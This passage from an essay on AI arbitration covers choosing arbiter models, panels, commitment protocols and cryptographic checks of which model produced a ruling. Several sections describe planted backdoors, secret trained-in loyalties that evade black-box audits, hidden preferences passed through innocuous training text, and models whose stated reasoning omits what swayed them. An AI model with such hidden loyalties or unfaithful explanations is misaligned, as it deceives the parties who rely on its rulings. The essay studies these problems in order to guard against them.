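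The parties can test whether their burden-of-proof clause works by running some old disputes through the model twice, once with the burden on the claimant and once with it on the respondent. The ruling should change when the evidence is inconclusive and stay the same when it is clear. If hardly any rulings change, the model is probably applying a burden of its own.

### Agreeing on a model

The parties can also agree on the model itself. Rizner suggests naming a "model of record" in advance, much like the "Choice of Model" clauses that Arbel and Hoffman propose.

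The best time to agree on a model is before a dispute arises. Afterwards, each side can run the case file through every candidate and support whichever one rules in its favor. Suttle and Lillis' trials suggest that these test runs would be informative even though neither side knows what the other will argue. In 13 of their 15 hard appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher reasoning setting significantly favored one party across a mix of stronger and weaker advocates. In six of those cases it favored the side that had won in the real court, and in the other seven it favored the side that had lost.

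A contract that names a model version needs a plan for that version's withdrawal. Suttle and Lillis had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in their follow-up experiment because Google had withdrawn the Gemini 3 Pro preview they started with. Even while a dated version is available, its behaviour may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. In May 2026, all eight runs showed the effect under study, and in June none of eight identical runs did. The researchers infer that the provider updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and a change in the software that serves the model might also explain the difference.

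The contract could therefore name a successor model and require a test before the parties switch to it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples can show how a new version's scoring has changed. If its scores have only shifted up or down, the parties can correct for the shift. If it ranks the examples differently, they have to score everything again, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, they should not use it. For an arbiter, the examples would be past disputes, including some with inconclusive evidence.

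Parties who cannot agree on one model could strike models from a list, as they sometimes do with human arbitrators, or draw one at random. Suppose a list has five models, which rule for the claimant in 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the same test cases. The claimant strikes the two lowest and the respondent strikes the two highest, which leaves the one at 20%. Striking removes the extremes, but if most of the models on the list favour respondents, the remaining model will too.

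If both sides have already run the actual dispute through the models, striking instead gives the same result as a majority vote of the list. Suppose three of the five models rule for the owner and two for the builder. The builder strikes two of the three that rule for the owner, and the owner strikes the two that rule for the builder. The remaining model rules for the owner, so whoever compiled the list has decided the case.

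The Wolters Kluwer article recommends lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and its version, and a right to challenge a model whose disposition creates a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. Disclosing the version would be of little use to a customer with a $60 claim, who has not tested any models. It would help more if the institution that keeps the list also published how often each model rules for claimants on the same set of cases. Publishing these rates would give both sides the same information, though a low rate would not prove that a model is wrong, since the claims may be weak.

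Challenges to the model should normally come before the ruling. A party who could challenge it after losing would only need to find another model that disagrees, which should be easy in a close case. A party who later discovers that the other side hid its own test results could be an exception.

### What a panel adds

Ast, George and Dean think a panel of several models may be the most important safeguard. Because AI models cost so much less than human arbitrators, the three imagine panels of dozens of models, like the large juries of ancient Athens.

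The majority verdict of three arbiters can be more accurate than the verdict of any one of them if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. But if the three always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If they err together in half of the cases and independently in the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

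Current models seem far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If three judges of that accuracy were independent, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, but the models' majority was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly below the models' average of 71%.

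A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the 400 pairs ρ was 0.56, so the three models' votes contained as much information as the votes of 1.41 independent judges. The formula does not predict how often the majority will be right. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a panel of dozens would provide less information than two independent judges.

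Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors in Hossain and colleagues' main panel of five small open-weight models, with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21, but its members were right just 63% of the time on the same 400 pairs. Running one model repeatedly is worse. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 and MiniMax models and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs.

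Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority agreed with most of 100 human annotators 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel. Because the annotators' answers were treated as correct, some of the models' shared errors may be cases in which the models were reasonable and the annotators were not.

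A panel's level of agreement can still indicate how much to trust its ruling. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, which implies they were right on only about 63% of the rest. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so the builder should not treat nine votes against him as nine separate findings. But he has more reason to accept a unanimous ruling than a divided one, and the contract could send divided cases to a human.

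A panel of models also has a leaning. If ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had decided the Lemon complaints by majority vote, the customer would have won between four and seven of the 99, close to the result from Opus 4.8 alone. The two versions of Claude agreed on a win for the customer in four cases, and ChatGPT's three votes for customers could have created at most three more majorities. Adding models averages out their leanings only if some lean toward each side, so the parties still have to agree on which models to include and on the burden of proof.

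A panel protects better against capture than a single arbiter does. Someone who secretly controls one of three arbiters cannot outvote the other two, but that arbiter's vote still decides the case when the other two disagree.

### When a related model writes a submission

The effect of choosing a particular arbiter can also depend on the software each side uses to write its case. *Who Judges Matters* tested whether models prefer text written by models in their own family, meaning the same developer's series. Models from four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Within its own family, each model judged only the writing of a larger or smaller model, never its own.

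In all four model families, the same answers received more support from a judge in their own family than from judges in the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading. That comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Familiarity may be part of the reason judges favored their own family, since each word of that family's text was about twice as predictable to them.

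The builder could therefore gain a small advantage if his lawyer drafts with a model from the arbiter's family and the owner's lawyer does not. Newer models may behave differently. The parties could choose an arbiter from a family that neither side uses, or have one model rewrite both submissions. A panel drawn from several families would weaken the preference, but whoever picks the members would still have influence. In the same experiment, switching from an even balance of families to a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the results.

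## Checking which model ran and whether it can be trusted

Naming a model in the contract helps the builder only if that model decides his case. He may doubt that the agreed model, with the agreed instructions, produced the ruling. He may also doubt the model itself, since somebody could have trained it to favour the owner. Proving which model and instructions were used would not settle this second doubt.

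### A sealed-submission protocol

The parties can guard against substitution with commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, using a function for which nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. A party can publish the fingerprint today and reveal the file next month, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the file is the same. If the file is short enough to guess, the party first adds a long random string to it so the other side cannot test guesses against the fingerprint.

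The builder and the owner could proceed like this:

1. When they sign the contract, they choose a file of model weights, the software and type of machine that will run it, the instructions, and the sampling rule. The sampling rule covers the temperature, the number of runs and how to combine them.
2. They publish a commitment to each of these, and both keep copies.
3. When a dispute arises, each side writes its submission, attaches its evidence and sends the other side only a commitment.
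4. Once both commitments have arrived, both sides reveal their files. If one side refuses, the model decides without its submission.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for replies, so that each side can answer the other.
6. A public random number that nobody could have known earlier becomes the seed, the starting value for the model's random choices.
7. An operator runs the model on the revealed files and publishes the whole output.
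8. Each side has two weeks to rerun the case or check a proof of the run. The contract specifies what happens if the results differ.

Without the sealing, whichever side submitted second could test its drafts on the model against the other side's actual text.

Setting the seed after submission also prevents the builder from choosing a draft to suit it. Suppose he has a draft that wins in 40% of random runs. If he knew the seed, he could test ten trivially different versions and submit one that wins. If the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one winning would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. When the seed is set after he submits, his chance stays at about 40%. The protocol doesn't stop him from searching for a draft that wins more often on average.

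### What a customer of a hosted model cannot see

With a hosted model, the parties send text to a company and receive text back, so they never see the weights and cannot compute a fingerprint of them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a provider could make in between. The provider could use a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, ignore the early part of a long file, shorten the reasoning, change hidden instructions or reuse its answer to a similar request.

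Most of these changes save the provider money, which is the motive Song mainly considers. But a provider that wanted the owner to win could also make hidden changes, such as adding an instruction to treat missing workers as the main cause of any delay. A signed receipt from the provider would not reassure the builder, because it comes from the company he suspects.

Customers can miss even accidental changes to a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. On rough measures of tool use, some companies' versions reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version. The paper also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A slight tendency to rule for owners would be much harder to spot.

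### Rerunning an open model

If the weights are public, either side can rent a machine and run the case again. An honest rerun may still produce a different ruling, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can depend on the type of chip and how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

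The parties can avoid most of this by fixing the chip and the software and using routines that always add numbers in the same order. An honest rerun should then match exactly, and any difference is evidence of a mistake or of cheating. Such routines can be slow. Song reports that one library of reproducible operations slowed a single chip by 58% to 98%, but this hardly matters when the model has only one $60,000 dispute to decide.

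Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for machines that do not match. A model gives each possible next word a score *ℓ*. A common sampling program adds a random number *g*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the word with the highest total. A checker with the same seed can generate the same random numbers. The checker feeds the finished ruling through the model in one pass and, at each word, computes

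δ = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*ₖ + *T*·*g*ₖ)

where *v* is the word the checker would have picked and *k* is the word in the ruling. The gap δ is zero when they are the same word, which happened more than 98% of the time between honest machines. Small gaps probably come from rounding, while large ones suggest a different model, setting or seed.

They tested this on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. By averaging the gaps over 300 word fragments, they could detect almost without error when a model's weights had been compressed to four bits each. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 fragments to detect. The method therefore works best for checking a provider's general conduct, but the builder may care about a single word in a single ruling.

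If the agreed model scored "owner" well above "builder" where the published ruling has "builder", the gap between the scores should be large enough to flag the ruling. In a close case the two words may be nearly tied, and different machines running the model correctly could produce either. An operator who favoured the owner could then run the case on several machines and publish a ruling for the owner if any of them produced one. The parties can limit this by agreeing on one type of machine, or by treating a ruling that changes when the model is correctly rerun as a tie.

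Karvonen and colleagues also describe a check that uses fewer resources and compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can recognise four-bit weights from two word fragments. But an operator could write any ruling it wanted and feed that text through the correct model, and the record would match even though the model never chose those words. The check may be acceptable to a customer who mainly wants to know that the provider used the expensive model, but it is useless to a builder who suspects that somebody else wrote the ruling.

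### Trusted hardware

When the weights are secret, the parties need other evidence of what ran. Some chips have a protected mode in which they sign a statement of the software and data they loaded. The builder can compare this statement with the commitments in the contract without seeing the weights. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which this mode reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Because the extra work is small, the method suits large models.

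The parties now have to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its secret keys, its built-in software and its defences against attempts to read secrets from the chip's physical behaviour. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Nvidia itself says the H100's protected mode does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". The builder should therefore object if the machine is kept in the owner's office.

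### Proofs of the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that a model the provider has committed to turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds such a proof one layer at a time. A language model passes numbers through a series of layers. The provider commits to each layer's output and proves that the layer computed it correctly from the previous layer's output. If every proof is valid and the commitments match, the whole run was correct. Wang puts the chance of a successful forgery at about 3 in 10³⁷ under standard cryptographic assumptions.

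The proofs take up only about 83 kilobytes for a model with 12 layers, but they are slow to produce. Wang measured complete layers only for models that represent each word fragment with at most 128 numbers. At that size, one layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, Wang projects 68 seconds a layer on a graphics chip, or about 14 minutes in total.

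Other researchers have produced proofs for much larger models, and older estimates of how long this takes are misleading. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 word fragments from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. The estimate took the 803 seconds that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed to prove one pass through the model and counted a separate pass for every fragment. But a prover can check a finished text in one pass, as the checker does when rerunning an open model. *Sable* (2026) divides zkLLM's proving time among all the fragments in a pass and gets 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and fragment, or about 13 minutes for the same answer.

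*Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per fragment on a 32-billion-parameter model, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, though some of the improvement comes from a faster chip. If that rate held for a case file and ruling of 10,000 fragments, the proof would take roughly two and a half to four minutes. The proof would not hide the model's weights, but an open model's weights are already public. Song reports that another system, FlashProve, has produced proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model while keeping its weights secret, which took about 72 times the computing time of an ordinary pass.

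*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that they take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per fragment. Where the developers reported a slowdown, it was ten to 1,000 times. A chatbot company could not afford that on every answer. But if a ruling costs ten cents to produce, even a thousandfold slowdown would add about $100 to a $60,000 dispute.

Song's more basic objection is that these systems prove that a whole-number imitation of the model ran, rather than the version customers use. In one case the two versions chose the same next word only about 85% of the time. This is a serious problem for a provider with millions of customers, but the builder and the owner can name the whole-number version as their arbiter. Its rounding steps are fixed, so honest reruns would also match exactly. The builder and the owner should test that version before they sign, since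 its rulings may differ from those of the version customers use.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

Several research groups have reduced the computation needed for verification by checking only part of the model's run. In Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues' *TensorCommitments* (2026), the provider commits to its intermediate results, and a checker who has the model requests a selection of them and recomputes it. On models with 9 billion to 14 billion parameters, this added less than 1% to the provider's time, took the checker about 12 milliseconds, and caught about 95% to 96% of the attacks tested. However, the parties have to trust whoever performed a one-time setup, and the researchers acknowledge that the method does not prove that the whole run was correct. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a similar approach on a model with 7 billion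 parameters. The provider could commit to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that commits to every stage of a model's computation, then proves the first, the last and a few others picked at random. In its test on GPT-2, the checker rejected the proof after someone changed one fragment of the output. Song reports that on a 70-billion-parameter model, the system took about 21 minutes to prove five of 163 stages: the first, the last and three picked at random from the other 161. If a cheat altered only one of those 161, the random picks would catch it less than 2% of the time.

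Song's own system covers the model as it runs, along with secret weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, proving a reply took just under ten minutes, about 103 times as long as producing it, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 11 seconds. Song also proved replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, but sampled only 6 points instead of the full setting's 153. In a separate trial on the smaller model, the checker accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 kinds of tampering.

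By default, however, a provider can replace nearly half of the words in a reply and still pass. Song acknowledges this limit and explains that the system targets providers who cut costs, usually by cheating on much of the computation. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still let through a change from "owner" to "builder". Sampling is a reasonable way to catch a provider that cheats all its customers a little, but for a single ruling the parties need a complete proof or an exact rerun.

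Even a complete proof of which model ran would not reveal a provider's hidden instructions. A cryptographic commitment can show that the instructions haven't changed since last month, but they may already have favoured owners then. The parties should accept only instructions they can both read in full.

### A correct run of a disloyal model

If someone had trained the agreed model to favor the owner, the proof that its weights produced the ruling would still be valid, because the model would have run as trained. Wang therefore lists training verification and data poisoning as outside NanoZK's scope.

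Researchers are also working on proofs of how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a test of 512 word fragments, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Such proofs might one day show that particular data produced particular weights, but somebody would still have to judge the data, and reading it may not be enough. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model can pass a preference to another through training text on unrelated subjects, in which neither people nor content filters find anything wrong.

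Theory also gives reason to doubt that any audit can be complete. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, a secret weakness that no efficient test will find by running it on chosen inputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. For some simple kinds of network, and under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of a mathematical problem, the paper proves that even an auditor with all the weights could not tell the altered network from an honestly trained one.

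The result means that an auditor who has only questioned a model cannot promise the builder that the model has no hidden loyalties. Some hidden loyalties may still be detectable, because the result covers only trainers who use special constructions, and its stronger version does not cover today's language models.

Practical audits can fail too. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models missed a trained-in loyalty when they didn't know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did.

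### Looking for the difference between two models

Talaei and colleagues use more than a model's answers: they assume that the auditor has both the suspect model and the base model it came from. A secret preference may never appear in the suspect model's text on other subjects, but it still slightly changes the model's word probabilities on those subjects.

One way to find a suspect model's hidden preference is to attach a small trainable add-on to the base model and leave the rest unchanged. The add-on is trained on 5,000 ordinary prompts to make the base model reproduce the suspect model's probabilities, a process called distillation. The add-on has about 4 million adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 3 billion, so it cannot copy every difference between the two models. It picks up the strongest and most consistent differences, which exaggerates the hidden preference enough for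 it to show in ordinary answers. Standard auditing programs can then send test questions to the altered model.

The test used one model with a hidden preference for owls and another with a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. Two auditing programs, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, each examined every version in 30 sessions. The table gives the share of sessions in which the program identified the preference.

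| Preference and auditing program | Suspect model | Base with small add-on | Full-size copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% | 17% |
| Owls, AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% | 11% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% |
| Fanta, AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% | 40% |

A full-size copy did much worse than the small add-on because, Talaei and colleagues explain, it has room to reproduce the many small differences that keep the preference hidden. They think the add-on did well partly because it works similarly to the technique they used to plant the preferences, so the method might do less well against an attacker who used another technique. They did get similar improvements with a different family of models and after further training of the suspect.

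The method would help the parties most if an arbitration institution took a public model and adapted it for legal work. An auditor could then compare the two versions and look for anything the institution had added. The comparison would miss a loyalty that was already in the public model, because both versions would share it. Unlike these auditors, who did not know what to look for, the builder knows which party he suspects and can concentrate on cases like his that involve the owner. How much a pass should reassure him depends on how often captured models fail the audit.

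### Arrangements that need less trust

The parties can also choose a model that neither side had much opportunity to corrupt. They can start by excluding models that either side made or adapted. Talaei and colleagues point out that anyone in the supply chain can introduce a preference into a model, including a contractor that provides training data, so each side should also disclose its links to companies in that chain.

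The parties can also insist on a model whose weights were published before they began negotiating. The owner could hardly have paid the trainer to bias the model in a dispute that nobody had foreseen. This protects the builder better against a small local owner than against a famous developer or a government, because a trainer might have made the model favour one of those years in advance. It also fails if the trainer taught the model to favour whoever put a secret signal in their submission, and later sold that signal to the owner. Having a neutral model rewrite both submissions in plain words might remove the signal, but the parties could not be sure that it had.

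The model's maker can be an interested party even if it doesn't know about the dispute. The owner's building might be a data centre that the maker plans to rent, or the owner might be one of its largest customers. A maker that sells arbiters to companies such as Lemon, the cryptocurrency exchange, also has a commercial reason to favour those companies over the customers who complain about them. The parties could find any resulting bias towards respondents in general by testing the model on old disputes, but a bias towards one particular firm would be harder to find.

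The two sides could instead each choose a model and agree to be bound only by a ruling that both models reach. If the builder loses, the model he picked has also ruled against him, so he cannot blame the loss on the owner's model being captured. When the models disagree, the case goes to another decider, such as a human arbitrator. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models disagreed on about a quarter of hard appeals.

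This arrangement reduces what a side gains by capturing a model, but doesn't eliminate the gain. Suppose honest models rule for each side half the time and agree in 75% of cases. They then agree on the builder in 37.5% of cases, agree on the owner in 37.5%, and disagree in 25%. If the owner instead chooses a model that always rules for owners, the two models can never agree on the builder. The owner wins whenever the builder's honest model rules for the owner, which is half the time, and the other half of cases go to the human. If the human decides those evenly, the owner wins 75% of all cases, compared with 50% when both models are honest and 100% when a single captured arbiter decides every case.

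If each side chooses a model loyal to it, the models will always disagree and the human will decide everything. The contract could discourage this by charging the human's fee to the side whose model the human overrules. It could also require both models to pass the same swap tests first. The models should come from different makers and different base models, since two models with the same origin could both be loyal to a third party or to one of the sides.

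The same arrangement could work when a model's maker is a party to the dispute. The other side would suspect the maker's model of favoring the maker, and the maker would suspect a rival's model of the opposite bias. If both models give the same ruling, each side should find it acceptable.

### Would written reasons be enough?

A sceptic might think these checks are unnecessary. People assess a judge's written reasons without inspecting the judge's brain. If a ruling quotes the contract, gives the right dates and reaches its conclusion by valid steps, it might not matter what produced it.

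This is a good reply when the agreed principle settles the case, because the builder can then follow the argument himself. It is weaker in a close case, where an arbiter can write a respectable argument for either side, as the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study did. A captured arbiter could pick the winner first and then write the argument for that side.

A model's explanations can also leave out what influenced its answers even when no one has captured the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

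Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps only somewhat. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints about the answer to questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, and current ones may mention such hints more or less often. But the result is a reason not to treat a model's full reasoning as a complete record of what influenced its answer. A party's name could likewise influence a ruling without being mentioned in the reasoning.

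The parties can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the arbiter holds the builder responsible because his crew was missing, they can rerun the case with a full crew. If he still loses, the missing crew did not decide the case, even if the arbiter wrote that it did. If he wins, the missing crew did matter, but the builder's name may also have influenced the ruling.

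## Human arbitrators compared with AI

A human arbitrator cannot hear the builder's case afresh in a version where the crew was at full strength or the two firms' names were swapped, because she would remember the first hearing. The builder would have to rely on other safeguards, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

### What supports a human ruling

The parties usually help choose the arbitrator. In large cases, each side typically appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints a third as chair, as *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* describes. In smaller cases, the parties often receive a list of names, strike the ones they distrust and rank the rest.

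UNCITRAL's Model Law requires prospective arbitrators to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, so an engineer who plays golf with the owner should probably disclose that. A party with such doubts can challenge the arbitrator. Unless the parties agreed on another procedure, the tribunal rules on the challenge before the party can take it to court, so a sole arbitrator rules on a challenge to herself.

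The Model Law also requires written reasons unless the parties waive them. The loser can check them for mistakes, but may not be able to do much about any he finds. A court can annul an award if one side had no chance to present its case, for example, but not merely because the arbitrator misread "caused". US courts also have little power to overturn or change awards, as Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) note in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*. So the main restraint on a convenient reading of the contract is the arbitrator's reputation. An arbitrator who favours owners should lose work from builders if they find out.

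International Arbitration, a law firm's website, summarises a debate among practitioners about whether letting each side appoint an arbitrator makes the result more trustworthy. Jan Paulsson, a prominent lawyer, argued that an arbitrator who acts partly as one side's advocate cannot have the confidence of both. Albert Jan van den Berg alleged that arbitrators nearly always dissent when the side that appointed them loses. Johnny Veeder defended party appointment as the "keystone" of international arbitration.

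### Favouring the side that made the appointment

Van den Berg's observation has two possible explanations. The owner may have picked an arbitrator who was already hard on builders (a selection effect), or an even-handed arbitrator may start leaning towards the owner because the owner appointed her (an affiliation effect). Researchers cannot easily separate the two effects using past cases, because the parties did not choose their arbitrators at random.

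In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) tested whether professional arbitrators favor the party that appoints them. They asked participants how the parties to an imaginary dispute should divide the costs of the arbitration. Some participants were told which party had appointed them, while others had a blind appointment and did not know who had chosen them. Puig reports results for 266 participants in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a summary published by Wolters Kluwer. Those who knew which party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay.

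Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the appointment itself must have caused most of this difference. But arbitrators have a lot of discretion over costs, and the effect may be smaller on a question that the contract answers more clearly. The participants also decided alone, whereas on a real tribunal two appointed arbitrators might lean in opposite directions and leave the decision to the chair.

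Puig recommends blind appointments, which would prevent the affiliation effect unless the arbitrator guessed who had chosen her. They would not stop the owner from picking someone who dislikes builders, or remove other influences. *The David Effect* (2017) reports an experiment in which 257 international arbitrators read about a dispute between an investor and a state. They were more likely to award a winning state its legal costs if it was poor than if it was rich.

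The parties can keep a model from learning which of them proposed using it by leaving that out of the file. They can also test whether this information would affect its decision by telling it in one run that the builder proposed it and in another that the owner did. The test seems worth running because Suttle and Lillis suspect that training rewards models for agreeing with users.

### How one side gets better arbitrators from a random list

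Letting both sides strike names from a list of arbitrators is meant to protect them both, but it works badly when only one side knows the names. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied this in disputes between US investors and their financial advisers. FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, runs these arbitrations. For a small case, it draws ten arbitrators at random and sends both sides the list. For a larger case, it sends three lists, and the sides choose one arbitrator from each.

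The researchers collected 4,699 consumer disputes from 1998 to 2019. The typical consumer asked for $240,000 and got 35% of it. They compared arbitrators in the same place and period, adjusting for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount requested, or $33,600 less on a typical claim.

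Adding the arbitrators' identities to the analysis raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19% to 55%. This increase overstates their influence because, with thousands of arbitrators and few cases each, some of the fit is due to chance. When Egan and colleagues assigned arbitrators to cases at random, the analysis still explained 37%. The 14-point figure is more reliable because it already accounts for this kind of noise.

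For 536 cases, the data also include the original lists of candidates from which each side struck names. Among arbitrators on the same list, those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. Differences between cases cannot easily explain this gap. If both sides were equally good at striking, an arbitrator who favoured the industry would have no better chance of selection than one who favoured consumers. Brokerages reportedly keep private lists of whom to strike, while most consumers go through arbitration only once.

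As a simplified example, suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 30%, 35%, 40% and so on up to 75% of the claim. Each side strikes the four least favorable to it, and chance decides between the remaining two, who would award 50% and 55%.

| Who knows how the arbitrators rule | Who can still be chosen | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | The two who would award 50% and 55% | 52.5% |
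| Only the firm | Any of the six who would award 30% to 55% | 42.5% |

The consumer in the bottom row strikes names too, but does so blindly, so the strikes do not raise the average.

The arbitrators can then make things worse without taking a bribe, because they earn a fee only when they get a case. The arbitrator who would award 60% never gets a case from this firm, but if she cuts her awards to 54%, she replaces the colleague at 55%, who then has a reason to go down to 53%. Egan and colleagues show that if arbitrators cared only about fees, they would all end up making the lowest possible award. Most presumably care about fairness too, and the researchers estimate that an arbitrator will go one percentage point below what she thinks is fair for about $100 in extra income.

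They estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by 8% of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. About 60% of the gain would come from ending the firms' advantage in striking names, and 40% from ending the competition among arbitrators to please firms. A consumer who hires an expert to strike names can avoid only the first part of the loss, because all the arbitrators on the list have already shifted in the firms' favor to improve their chances of being chosen.

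These estimates are less certain than the finding about the lists. They depend on a model in which consumers know nothing about individual arbitrators, and nobody can observe what an arbitrator thinks is fair. Awards rose by about five points after FINRA cut the number of strikes from unlimited to four per list in 2007. The researchers used that rise to set the model's parameters, so although it appears to support the estimates, it is not an independent check on them.

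Disclosure did not solve the problem. FINRA sends consumers a report on each candidate's jobs, education, conflicts of interest and past cases. Consumers could in principle use it to work out how each candidate tends to rule, but Egan and colleagues think they are unlikely to do so. Consumers with specialist lawyers did get arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators chosen for consumers who represented themselves, although the two groups of consumers may differ in other ways.

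Paying arbitrators more would not solve the problem either. The researchers estimate that doubling the fee would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder for each case. Competition would help if both sides were well informed, since an arbitrator who favored either side would lose work. Earlier studies of unions and employers, who both use arbitration often, found that arbitrators were more or less interchangeable.

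Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, also say the danger is greatest in cases between a repeat player and somebody with a single dispute. The builder and the owner fit that description if the owner puts up a building every year and the builder has never been to arbitration.

### The provider's next contract

A language model earns no fee and has no career, so it has no reason of its own to please the owner in the hope of another case, but the company that sells its rulings does. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) presents automated arbitration as a product in its title and advertises it as predictable, efficient and "very cheap".

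The incentive could work on a provider much as it does on human arbitrators. If a provider offers two versions of a model, one may rule for customers less often than the other, as happened with the two versions of Claude that decided the Lemon complaints. A company that names the provider in its terms of sale can compare the two and buy the one whose rulings cost it less. The provider then learns which version sells. This could happen even if nobody has told the model to favour companies and everyone involved sincerely believes that the stricter version is more accurate.

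The provider also has more to lose than an arbitrator. A FINRA arbitrator who annoys a brokerage might lose the $1,200 fee for a typical four-day case. The American Arbitration Association handled 68,000 consumer cases in 2020. At a hypothetical $100 per case, a provider with that many cases would take in $6.8 million a year, much of it from companies that could switch providers.

Human arbitration institutions are in a similar position, since companies choose them too. The American Arbitration Association appears in more than 80% of the arbitration clauses that a US regulator studied in credit card, bank account and mobile phone contracts. But each human arbitrator can still refuse to favour the companies that choose the institution, whereas an AI provider can change every future ruling by releasing one new version.

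An AI arbiter still has the repeat-player problem if one side buys the service. The parties can avoid most of it by agreeing on a model whose weights are already public and equally splitting a flat fee for someone to run it. Egan and colleagues similarly suggest that human arbitrators would have less reason to please firms if part of their pay were a fixed wage.

Publishing how often a provider's customers win would also help the weaker side, but less than it might seem, because a provider could tune its model until each side won half the time, even if one side deserved to win far more often. A human arbitrator could balance her record in the same way.

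### A war-crimes appeal

The experiments so far concern bias towards a party. Other researchers have asked whether human judges and AI apply the law at all when something else inclines them towards a different decision.

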